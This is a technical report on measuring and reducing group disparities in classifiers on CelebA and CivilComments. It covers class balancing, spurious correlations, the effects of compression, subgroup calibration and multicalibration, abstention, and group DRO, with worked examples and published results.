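With $\pi = 0.113$, balancing multiplies the odds by about 7.8, so a comment that scores 0.5 after balancing would have scored 0.113 before. For an ideal model, balancing therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.113. If lowering the ordinary model's threshold raises its worst-group accuracy as much as balancing does, the model's scores already separated the comments by label, and its threshold was too high for the rare label.

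Class imbalance also matters on CelebA, where 15% of the training photographs show blond people. When Yang and colleagues showed the model blond and non-blond people equally often, without using gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1%. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that a network trained on all 40 CelebA attributes predicts the rarer value of an attribute only about 90% as often as it occurs. For "Oval Face" the figure was 84%, or 52% when they trained a network on that attribute alone.

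On CivilComments, the same resampling by Yang and colleagues lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 63.2% to 61.0%. This seems to contradict Koh and colleagues, but the two experiments used different data. The test set in *Change is Hard* has 71,854 entries, exactly the sum of the 16 group sizes, so it evidently lists a comment once for each identity it mentions and leaves out comments that mention none. About 18% of those entries are toxic, which makes the imbalance milder. The baseline was also stronger, because its selection rule already favoured the worse class. Full balancing may therefore have overcorrected, causing more harmless comments to be classified as toxic. A gentler correction, weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size, reached 68.6%.

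### The errors that remain after balancing

The table shows all 16 group accuracies for the model that Koh and colleagues trained to balance its losses on the two labels. The identities are ordered by their share of toxic test comments.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Accuracy, toxic | Accuracy, non-toxic | Harmless comments flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 79.6% | 72.2% | 27.8% |
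| White | 28.2% | 78.8% | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| Male | 15.4% | 75.1% | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 72.0% | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| Female | 13.8% | 73.7% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 69.2% | 92.6% | 7.4% |

Balancing brought the model's accuracies on the toxic groups fairly close together, between 69% and 80%, but its accuracies on the non-toxic groups range from 72% to 93%. The model flags more than a quarter of the non-toxic comments that mention Black or White people, nearly four times the rate for non-toxic comments that mention Christians.

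The identities rank in almost the same order by false positive rate as by toxic share. A spurious correlation would produce this order, because a model that treats an identity as evidence of toxicity will do so most for the identities with the highest toxic shares. Harder cases would also produce it if discussions that mention Black people contain more borderline remarks.

The model seems to separate toxic from harmless comments less well when they mention Black, White, LGBTQ or Muslim identities, in addition to any shift in their scores. The mean of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones is between 75% and 76% for these four subgroups, and between 80% and 82% for the other four. If the model only scored all comments about an identity too high, it would catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones, so the mean would change less than either accuracy.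 Subgroup AUC would test the difference in separation directly.

### Testing for too few examples

Group size explains little of this pattern. The test set has 2,980 harmless comments that mention other religions and 3,335 that mention Black people, and the training set has similar proportions, yet accuracy on the two groups differs by 15 points. Balancing the training data by both toxicity and mentions of Black people gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.2%, no better than balancing by toxicity alone.

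Where numbers could matter more, as for blond men, an evaluator can measure how accuracy changes with the amount of data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_a = \text{noise}_a + \text{bias}_a + \text{variance}_a .$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make from the same inputs. Bias is the error that comes from a model too limited or too constrained to match that classifier. Variance is the error that comes from having one particular training set instead of another, and it usually falls as the data grow. In experiments on incomes, hospital deaths and book reviews, Chen and colleagues found that a group's error follows a simple curve in the number of training examples $n$:

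$$\text{error}_a(n) = \alpha_a\, n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a .$$

The constant $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose a model misses 70% of blond men when trained on a quarter of CelebA, 62% when trained on half and 58% when trained on all of it. The improvement halves with each doubling, which fits $\beta = 1$. The curve levels off at 54%, so more photographs of the same kind would remove at most four of the 58 points. Real curves are harder to interpret because $\delta_a$ is difficult to estimate while the error is still falling.

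The evaluator should shrink the whole training set at random, not just the group of interest. Removing only blond men would also strengthen the association between "man" and "not blond", so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of that association from the effect of having fewer examples.

### Testing for a spurious correlation

A CelebA baseline makes the kind of errors we would expect if it used gender as a cue for hair colour. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that missed 62.7% of blond men and 19.1% of blond women. It also labelled 4.1% of non-blond women as blond, but only 0.9% of non-blond men. The model leans towards "blond" for women and away from it for men, whereas the rarity of blond hair would push predictions towards "not blond" for everyone. This pattern is strong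 evidence that the model uses gender, but not proof, since men's blond hair might also be harder to recognise, for instance because it is shorter.

Bell and colleagues propose a statistic for how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty. They train one model in the standard way and a second in which each example's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group. Then they compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels $Y$ in the worst test group, with inputs $X$:

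$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{standard}})} .$$

A high $K$ means that the reweighted model explains the worst group much better. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, the highest of the 11 datasets tested, and 1.00 for CivilComments. Strengthening the correlation between label and attribute in altered versions of CelebA and Waterbirds raised $K$. It was only 0.22 for a set of animal and plant pictures in which a model could hardly detect the extra attribute, the continent.

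Yang and colleagues instead list class imbalance and unequal attribute frequencies as the problems with CivilComments, and do not count it among the datasets with a spurious correlation, which include CelebA. They measure the correlation by the statistical association between attribute and label in the data. Bell and colleagues object that this ignores how easily a model can learn the attribute. But $K$ is also flawed on CivilComments, because weighting by group size also gives more weight to toxic comments in general. Some of the 1.00 therefore probably reflects class imbalance. An evaluator could remove that part by replacing the standard model with a label-balanced one.

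The most direct test is to change the suspected cue and leave everything else alone. Mansouri did this on Waterbirds with photographs of waterbirds on water, a group the model classified with 92.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.2% after the birds were pasted onto other water backgrounds, so the editing itself did not lower accuracy. On land backgrounds, it fell to 40.6%. The model's dependence on the background was not visible in the original group's accuracy because the background and the label agreed there.

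On CivilComments, an evaluator can replace one identity with another in real comments and compare the scores. Someone has to check the edited comments, since a remark that is harmless about one religion may be a slur or make no sense about another. CelebA images are harder to edit because perceived gender depends on many features. An evaluator can still add lipstick or remove a beard without changing the hair, and make an unrelated edit of similar size as a control.

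Comparing scores between unedited comments is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, trained BERT on CivilComments in several ways, mostly with labels that other networks had generated. In every version, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity had about a 68% chance of scoring higher than a harmless comment that didn't, averaged over 13 identities. They treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased model, which is too strict if harmless comments about identities really are closer to being toxic on average.

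To check whether disagreement among raters explains the gap, an evaluator can repeat the comparison using only comments that no rater found toxic. If those that mention an identity still score higher than the rest, disagreement cannot be the main reason. The check is imperfect because Nanda and colleagues report that most comments have only four or six raters, too few to distinguish a comment that 2% of people would find toxic from one that 15% would.

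### Harder cases and infra-marginality

Infra-marginality can also produce false positive rates like those in the balanced model. Suppose raters call 5% of calm comments toxic and 60% of heated ones, whatever identity the comment mentions. The classifier can tell calm from heated but knows nothing more, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every heated comment. Two identities differ only in how heated the discussion about them is:

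| | Identity A | Identity B |
|---|---|---|
| Heated comments | 10% | 50% |
| Toxic comments | 10.5% | 32.5% |
| True positive rate | 57% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 4.5% | 30% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 60% | 60% |

The toxic shares are close to those for comments that mention Christians and Black people. The classifier flags harmless comments about identity B more than six times as often as harmless comments about identity A, though it applies the same rule to both and its flags are equally reliable for both. To equalize the false positive rates without flagging calm comments about A, a site would have to leave up some heated comments about B that it would remove if they were about A.

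*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates often reflect the distribution of risk in each group more than the quality of the decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both unless it gets more information or deviates from the best possible predictions.

This argument cannot justify every gap, because it takes the risks as given. In CivilComments, the risk is the chance that raters call a comment toxic. If raters judge the same words more harshly when they concern Black people, the measured risk includes that prejudice, and a model that reproduces it seems justified. Mislabelled examples can have the same effect.

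Noise is the hardest part of the gap to estimate, but on CivilComments an evaluator can check it roughly by splitting each comment's raters into two panels and counting how often the panels agree in each subgroup. If they agree less about comments that mention Black people, the evaluator should not expect any classifier to match the labels as well on those comments as on others. Because the panels will be small, the comparison between subgroups is more informative than the level of agreement. On CelebA, an evaluator would first have to collect new ratings.

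### What compression does to small groups

Companies often shrink a model before putting it on a phone or a busy server. Pruning sets most of its parameters to zero, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. A baseline result for the full model may not hold for the compressed one.

Hooker and colleagues pruned their CelebA model to different degrees, with 30 training runs at each level. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. They report how much each error rate rose relative to its starting value, and the last column applies those increases.

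| Error | Full model | Relative increase | After pruning (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 8.4% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 40.3% | 26.8% |
| Other men labelled blond | 0.93% | 49.5% | 1.4% |
| Other women labelled blond | 4.1% | 6.3% | 4.4% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the 49.5% increase for men and link it to the scarcity of blond men in the data. But that increase is in the error rate for men who are not blond, one of the two largest groups, and it amounts to less than half a point. Among blond people, pruning raised the error rate by 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men, so the gap between them narrowed slightly although both did worse. Accuracy on blond men, the worst group, fell from about 37% to 32%.

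Quantization did far less damage than pruning. Storing the parameters in 8 bits changed the 30 models' majority prediction on about 400 photographs, compared with 5,057 after 95% pruning. People with rare attributes are overrepresented in the photographs on which full and pruned models disagree, so an evaluator without group labels can start by inspecting those photographs.

Later results suggest that much of the harm comes from how developers prune. Iofinova and colleagues trained for longer and removed the smallest parameters across the whole network, instead of a fixed share from each layer. They removed 90% to 95% of the parameters from ResNet-18 models without a significant increase in any bias measure they used. Beyond 95%, bias increased for some attributes, although average accuracy was still at least as high as the full model's.

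But their main measure, bias amplification, can miss a failing group. For blond hair, it is the share of women among the people the model labels blond, minus the share of women among the people who are blond. Applying the error rates from Hooker and colleagues to the standard test set gives an amplification of about 1.4 points for the full model and almost zero for the pruned one. The measure improves even though all four error rates get worse, because the additional men mislabelled as blond offset the blond men the model misses. A developer who compresses a classifier should therefore measure accuracy in each group again.

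### Larger and newer models

ResNet-50 and BERT are now old and small. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently when models were pretrained on larger and more varied image datasets. Changing the architecture had mixed effects on images, and on text basic BERT was already competitive with the alternatives they tried.

Researchers still found disparities in the larger models they tested in 2026. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* found that scale alone did not sufficiently reduce bias on the CelebA task. Chance and Chang found disparities in moderation systems based on language models, but used posts from outside CivilComments, so their results do not show whether the gap on the 16 groups has changed.

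A current language model may also have been trained on the public test comments and their labels. It could then classify a rare group's test comments correctly because it has memorized them, as the CelebA baseline does with its training photographs, and still fail on new comments of the same kind. Testing it on newly written comments, labelled under the same instructions, would show whether it fails this way.

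## Measuring calibration and abstention by subgroup

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, 30% of the comments with a score of 0.3 should be toxic. Calibration matters when people use the score and not only the decision. Suppose a site sends every comment that scores above 0.2 to a moderator. With calibrated scores, it can predict how many of those comments are toxic. If the scores for comments about one identity group are too low, more abuse of that group stays up than the site expects.

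### Calibration error overall and by subgroup

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the test examples into bins by score, compares the mean score $\bar s_b$ in each bin with the share of positive examples $\bar y_b$, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of examples $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar s_b - \bar y_b\right| .$$

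In this invented example, a model gives 400 comments about two identities one of two scores:

| Score | Toxic, identity A | Toxic, identity B | Toxic, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| 0.7 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

Suppose a classifier gives every comment a toxicity score of 0.3 or 0.7. Overall, 30% of the comments scored 0.3 are toxic, as are 70% of those scored 0.7, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But every score is 0.2 too high for comments that mention identity A and 0.2 too low for those that mention identity B. The ECE is therefore 0.2 in each subgroup, but the errors cancel when the subgroups are combined.

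Measured calibration error can depend on the choice of bins. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) uses ten bins of equal width and also reports a smoothed version that averages over nearby scores instead of using bins. The two measures almost agreed on datasets of more than 100,000 examples. On small datasets, they sometimes differed enough to change which method looked best.

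Classifiers also tend to look worse calibrated on small subgroups than they are, because calibration error is measured with absolute differences, so sampling errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the true toxicity rate in a bin is exactly 30%, as the scores predict, the rate in a sample of 50 comments will still differ from it by about 5 points on average. Taking the worst of many subgroups exaggerates the error further, just as the lowest of many measured accuracies tends to be too low.

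Evaluators measure calibration on subgroups, such as all men, rather than on groups split by true label, such as blond men. Every blond man has the true label "blond", so a score of 0.6 for that label would count as 40 points too low for each of them, even if exactly 60% of all men who receive that score are blond. When everyone in a group has the same true label, the calibration error is one minus the average score for that label, so it is zero only if every score is 1.

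### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When the share of positive examples differs between subgroups, a classifier generally cannot be calibrated in every subgroup and also have equal error rates across them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017), and Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

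The proof for scores is short. Let $\pi$ be the toxic share in a subgroup, $m_1$ the average score of its toxic comments and $m_0$ the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the toxic share, so

$$\pi\, m_1 + (1-\pi)\, m_0 = \pi, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{m_0}{1-m_1} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} .$$

If two subgroups have the same $m_0$ and $m_1$, they must also have the same $\pi$, unless the model is perfect, with $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$.

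In the CivilComments-WILDS test set, about 9% of comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with about 32% of those that mention Black people. The ratio of toxic to nontoxic comments is therefore about 0.10 for comments that mention Christians and 0.46 for those that mention Black people. If a calibrated model gives toxic comments an average score of 0.7 in both subgroups, nontoxic comments must average 0.03 when they mention Christians and 0.14 when they mention Black people.

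For decisions, the relation involves precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} .$$

Suppose a model catches 70% of toxic comments both among those that mention Christians and among those that mention Black people, and 75% of its flags are correct in each subgroup. It then flags 294 of the 12,101 harmless comments that mention Christians (2.4%) and 359 of the 3,335 that mention Black people (10.8%). To equalize these false positive rates, a developer would have to accept different precision or different detection rates for the two subgroups.

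*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) cites Kleinberg and colleagues in warning that a well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily a fair one. Which property matters more depends on how the scores are used. If moderators read them, a score of 0.6 should mean the same thing whatever identity a comment mentions. If the site deletes comments automatically, people who write harmless comments have more reason to care about the false positive rate.

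A developer can also first calibrate the scores within every subgroup and then choose thresholds that meet an error-rate target. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for a variety of fairness constraints, the best rule of this kind is a threshold that depends on one parameter per subgroup, even when subgroups overlap. The drawback is that equally risky comments can get different decisions, as in the earlier example of calm and heated comments.

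### Multicalibration and how to correct for it

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires calibration within every subgroup of a chosen collection $\mathcal G$, including overlapping ones. Writing $f(x)$ for the score and $y$ for the true label, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y - f(x) \mid f(x) = v,\; x \in g\,\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every subgroup } g \in \mathcal G \text{ and every score } v .$$

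In practice, evaluators allow a small tolerance and measure how far a model is from meeting the condition, but they use different measures whose values are not comparable. Hansen and colleagues report the highest calibration error in any subgroup, which is 0.2 in the invented example. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, define a multicalibration error that also weights each subgroup by its share of the data. Each identity makes up half of the comments in the example, so this error is 0.1. The binned form of the definition in Futami and Ishida (2026), *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, counts only the worst combination of one subgroup and one bin, weighted by its size, which gives 0.05.

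Weighting by size can hide a serious failure in a small subgroup. Comments that mention Black people make up 3.6% of the CivilComments-WILDS test set. If the scores for all these comments were 0.20 too low, their weighted error would be only 0.007.

The original correction algorithm repeatedly looks for a violation and patches it. A developer applies it to a trained model as follows:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
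2. Divide the scores into bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1.
3. For every combination of a subgroup and a bin, compare the mean score with the share of positive examples. Skip combinations with too few examples.
4. If every difference is within the tolerance, stop.
5. Otherwise, choose a combination with too large a difference, shift all its scores by that difference, and add the shift to a list of rules.
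6. Return to step 2, because some examples have moved to another bin and some also belong to other subgroups.

In the invented example, four corrections are enough. The scores for identity A fall from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.1 and 0.5, and those for identity B rise to 0.5 and 0.9. If some comments mentioned both identities, lowering the scores for A would also lower some scores for B, and the algorithm would need further rounds.

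To score a new comment, the developer applies the rules one at a time in the order the algorithm found them. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the published pseudocode leaves out this ordered list of rules, without which the corrections would be useless on new data. The developer must also know which subgroups each new comment belongs to. On CivilComments that information comes from human raters, so a site using the method would need a second classifier to detect identity mentions, and its mistakes would lead to wrong corrections.

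The loop must end because each correction lowers the mean squared error of the scores. If a combination contains a share $q$ of the examples and its scores are off by $d$ on average, shifting them by $d$ lowers this error by $q d^2$. The error cannot fall below zero, so the loop can make only a limited number of corrections above a given size.

The amount of data is a tighter constraint. According to Hansen and colleagues, the number of examples the algorithm needs for its guarantee typically grows as $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires 16 times as many examples. With fewer examples than the guarantee requires, the algorithm can correct noise.

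### What the corrections achieved on CelebA and CivilComments

Multicalibration had a large theoretical literature before anyone systematically tested how often it is necessary. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups in each. They compared models left unchanged after standard training, models recalibrated without regard to subgroups, and models adjusted with a multicalibration algorithm.

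The three ordinary recalibration methods were temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant; Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities; and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The two multicalibration methods were the original algorithm and a newer family that treats the problem as a game in which one player looks for violations and the other corrects them.

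The CelebA task was to predict hair colour, with 18 subgroups such as men, women, people with eyeglasses and people with hats. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for this task. They fine-tuned DistilBERT for CivilComments. They held out up to 40% of the training data for the corrections, used validation data to choose each algorithm's settings, and averaged the results over three random splits. The table gives the smoothed calibration error, overall and in the worst subgroup.

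| Method | CelebA, ViT: overall | Worst | CelebA, ResNet-50: overall | Worst | CivilComments, DistilBERT: overall | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.070 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Platt scaling | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.007 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
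| Multicalibration, original | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| Multicalibration, game-based | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.007 | 0.043 |

With standard training, the worst subgroup's calibration error was about three to four times the overall calibration error in all three models. The original multicalibration algorithm more than halved the worst subgroup's error for the ViT. For the ResNet-50, the error fell from 0.028 to 0.024, which was no larger than the variation between runs, and accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%, probably because the model was trained on fewer photographs.

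Isotonic regression lowered the ResNet-50's overall calibration error by a third but raised the worst subgroup's error from 0.028 to 0.051, which is why an evaluator should measure subgroups separately. But on CivilComments it had the lowest worst-subgroup error of all the methods, although it uses no information about identities. Its lead over the multicalibration algorithms there is uncertain, because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007.

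Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, since it is fast and has no settings to tune. Multicalibration algorithms are sensitive to their settings, and searching for good ones can take hours. Given the ResNet-50 result, anyone who follows this advice should still check every subgroup afterwards. Hansen and colleagues also found that multicalibration did not improve on standard training for simple neural networks on tables of personal data, such as incomes and loan applications.

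Hansen and colleagues' CivilComments subgroups also differ from the usual ones. They list 18,961 comments that mention Christians in the whole dataset, but the WILDS test set alone has 13,361 under the majority-vote rule. Their "Christian" and "Not Christian" subgroups together leave out about 49,000 comments. These numbers would fit a rule that requires all raters to agree, which would remove the comments with the least certain identity labels. They also reshuffled the WILDS splits, so comments on the same article may appear in both training and test data.

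Jin and colleagues found a larger problem on CivilComments-WILDS, using its eight identities as subgroups. The worst subgroup's smoothed error was 0.119 for their uncorrected DistilBERT, about twice the figure in the table. The different subgroups, splits and training may all have contributed. These are the errors after each correction:

| Method | Worst-subgroup error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.119 |
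| Multiaccuracy | 0.071 |
| MCBoost, depending on the number of score levels | 0.065–0.091 |
| LSBoost, depending on the number of score levels | 0.037–0.046 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.025 |

Multiaccuracy requires only that the average score in each subgroup match its share of toxic comments. MCBoost, a version of the patching loop described above, did worse in most settings than the much simpler multiaccuracy correction. LSBoost corrects all subgroups together at each score level. Jin and colleagues' own method trains a collection of small decision trees on the model's score and the identity labels to minimize squared error, without first rounding the scores to fixed levels. Other methods do round, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) names this as part of the reason useful corrections are hard to build.

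These measurements usually require labelled examples from every subgroup, but Futami and Ishida show that weaker information can be enough. Suppose a site knows that 8% of all comments are toxic, and has a random sample of toxic comments and many unlabelled ones. If 5% of the toxic sample mentions Muslims and scores between 0.2 and 0.3, the site can estimate that 0.4% of all comments are toxic, mention Muslims and score in that range. It can also calculate the percentage implied by the classifier's scores, using only the unlabelled comments. If that percentage is 0.3%, the scores for this group are too low. In their experiments, such estimates could track those from full labels.

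Subgroup calibration has to be measured on held-out data, because the model has already fitted the training data and the worst subgroup may differ on new examples. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) tried to predict how much the multicalibration error of a ViT on CelebA would change from training to validation data. At every sample size, their estimate was far larger than the change they observed, so it cannot yet replace measuring the error on held-out photographs.

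### What good calibration leaves undetected

A model can have low calibration error in every subgroup and still fail on a smaller group within one of them. Only 2% of the men in CelebA are blond. A model that gave every man a score of 0.02 would be almost perfectly calibrated on men, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would miss every blond man. Even if it gave every man a score of zero, its calibration error on men would be only 0.02, lower than the worst-subgroup error of any model in the CelebA results above.

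An evaluator could add narrower subgroups, such as men whose hair a second model classifies as light. Adding "blond men" would not work, because applying the correction to a new photograph would require knowing its true label.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

In many uses, a classifier can abstain when its confidence is low and leave those cases to people, an approach called selective classification. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Developers usually expect selective accuracy to rise as coverage falls.

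Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including CelebA with a ResNet-50 and CivilComments with BERT. Their models were ordinary ones that had learned to classify every example. If $\hat p$ is the probability the model gives to its chosen label, its confidence is

$$\hat c = \tfrac12 \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

which is 0 at $\hat p = 0.5$ and 1 at about $\hat p = 0.88$. The model abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold $\tau$, and raising $\tau$ lowers coverage.

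Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but on CelebA, accuracy fell for the worst group, blond men. The model was more likely to be wrong about a blond man when it was more confident. On CivilComments, the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, and accuracy for that group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Results on Waterbirds and on a set of chest X-rays were also mixed.

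Abstaining could widen the accuracy gap between groups even where it helped every group. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Measuring confidence instead by how much the model's answers vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off gave similar results on all five datasets.

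### The margin distribution

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which equals the confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold removes the examples with margins closest to zero first, so accuracy depends on how many examples with positive and negative margins remain.

Suppose ten photographs of blond men have these margins:

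| Prediction | Margins |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 |
| Wrong | −0.3, −0.8, −1.2, −1.5, −1.8, −2.2 |

Accuracy is 40% if the model classifies every photograph. With a threshold of 1, it abstains on five photographs and gets one of the other five right, so accuracy falls to 20%.

If $F(t)$ is the share of examples with a margin of at most $t$, selective accuracy is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)} .$$

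Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, accuracy always rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and always falls if it starts below 50%. For example, a group whose margins are normally distributed with mean −0.25 and standard deviation 1 has an accuracy of 40% at full coverage, 32% at a threshold of 1 and 23% at a threshold of 2.

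This fits the CelebA result, because the model's accuracy started below 50% on blond men and far above 50% on average. The proof does not cover the mixed results on Waterbirds and the X-rays, where accuracy on the worst group started above 50% but the group's margins had a long tail of confident mistakes.

Temperature scaling cannot solve the problem for a two-class classifier. It multiplies every margin by the same positive number, so the examples keep their order and accuracy at any given coverage stays the same. Calibrating the scores for men as a whole does not solve it either. Among men with a calibrated score of 0.02 for "blond", the model confidently predicts "not blond" and is right 98% of the time. The other 2% are blond men, and abstaining on low-confidence predictions would remove few of these errors.

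### Comparison with abstaining without regard to group

Abstention may raise the worst group's accuracy but by less than it should. Jones and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference keeps as many correct and as many incorrect predictions as the classifier does, but picks each set at random, regardless of group. The two then have the same average accuracy and can differ only in how the kept predictions are distributed across groups.

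In the invented hair-colour results from the start of this report, the classifier was right on 9,500 of 10,000 photographs, including 80 of the 200 blond men. Suppose that after abstaining, it keeps 8,000 correct answers and 100 mistakes, for an average accuracy of 98.8%. The reference used for comparison keeps 84% of the correct answers and 20% of the mistakes in every group. For blond men, that leaves about 67 correct answers and 24 mistakes, which would raise accuracy from 40% to 74%. If the real classifier instead keeps 20 correct answers and 60 mistakes for blond men, its accuracy on them falls to 25%, even though its average accuracy is still 98.8%.

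The group-agnostic reference serves only for comparison, because building it requires the true labels. Jones and colleagues also construct a best case, the Robin Hood reference, which keeps the same total numbers of correct and incorrect answers but distributes them to make the groups' accuracies as equal as possible. On the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than even the group-agnostic reference.

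They also show why matching that reference is difficult. When the threshold first rises above zero, the model abstains only on borderline cases. The worst group can match the reference only if these cases are more common in it than in the other groups, by at least the ratio of its error rate to theirs. If the worst group has an error rate of 40% and the others 5%, borderline cases must be at least eight times as common in the worst group. This condition applies when the worst group's accuracy is above 50%, and simulated mixtures of normal distributions rarely met it.

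### Starting from a model with smaller gaps

The difficulty grows with the accuracy gap between groups at full coverage, so Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with group DRO models, which are trained to minimize the worst group's loss. These models had much more similar accuracies across groups before abstaining, and the worst group's margin distribution was closer to the average one. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic reference, though it still fell slightly short of the reference on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

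On CivilComments, two groups still improved slowly. When Jones and colleagues removed the comments that only 50% to 60% of raters had called toxic, the results followed the general pattern, so uncertain labels may explain the exception. Using this approach requires group labels for the training data.

Evaluations of a classifier that abstains should report accuracy and coverage for each group at the threshold in use. Accuracy estimates quickly become uncertain as coverage falls. If CelebA coverage among blond men falls to 20%, only 36 of the 180 test photographs remain, and at an accuracy of 40% the margin of error is about 16 points. Coverage also matters in itself, because abstaining can harm people in ways that selective accuracy doesn't measure. If a site holds comments the classifier abstains on until a moderator has read them, people who write about an identity with low coverage will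 wait longer to see their comments published, even if every final decision is correct.

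## Comparing methods that aim to close the gap

Researchers use CelebA and CivilComments to rank training methods. They train a model with a new method, choose its settings on the validation set, and report its worst-group test accuracy beside the published figures for other methods. Standard training usually scores between 40% and 60%. The better methods reach 80% to 90% on CelebA and about 70% on CivilComments. Ranking the better methods against each other is much harder because they use different amounts of information about the groups.

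### Which group labels a method needs

| Use of group labels | Examples |
|---|---|
| Every training example, and the validation set | Group DRO, reweighting or subsampling by group |
| Validation set, to fit part of the model and choose settings | Retraining the last layer |
| Validation set, to choose settings only | Upweighting a first model's errors |
| Nowhere | Class balancing, with settings chosen by class accuracy |

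CelebA's validation set is about an eighth the size of its training set, so labelling only the validation set requires far fewer labels. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, address the intermediate case, where only part of the training set has group labels. Their method trains the model against the assignment of examples to groups that gives the highest loss while keeping each group's share of the data roughly right, rather than guessing the missing labels. If the true assignment also has those shares, the resulting loss is at least as high as the true worst-group loss, so lowering it also limits the true loss.

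### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average loss of standard training with the average loss of the worst group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples, the objective is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Training only on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for every group, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two updates:

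$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

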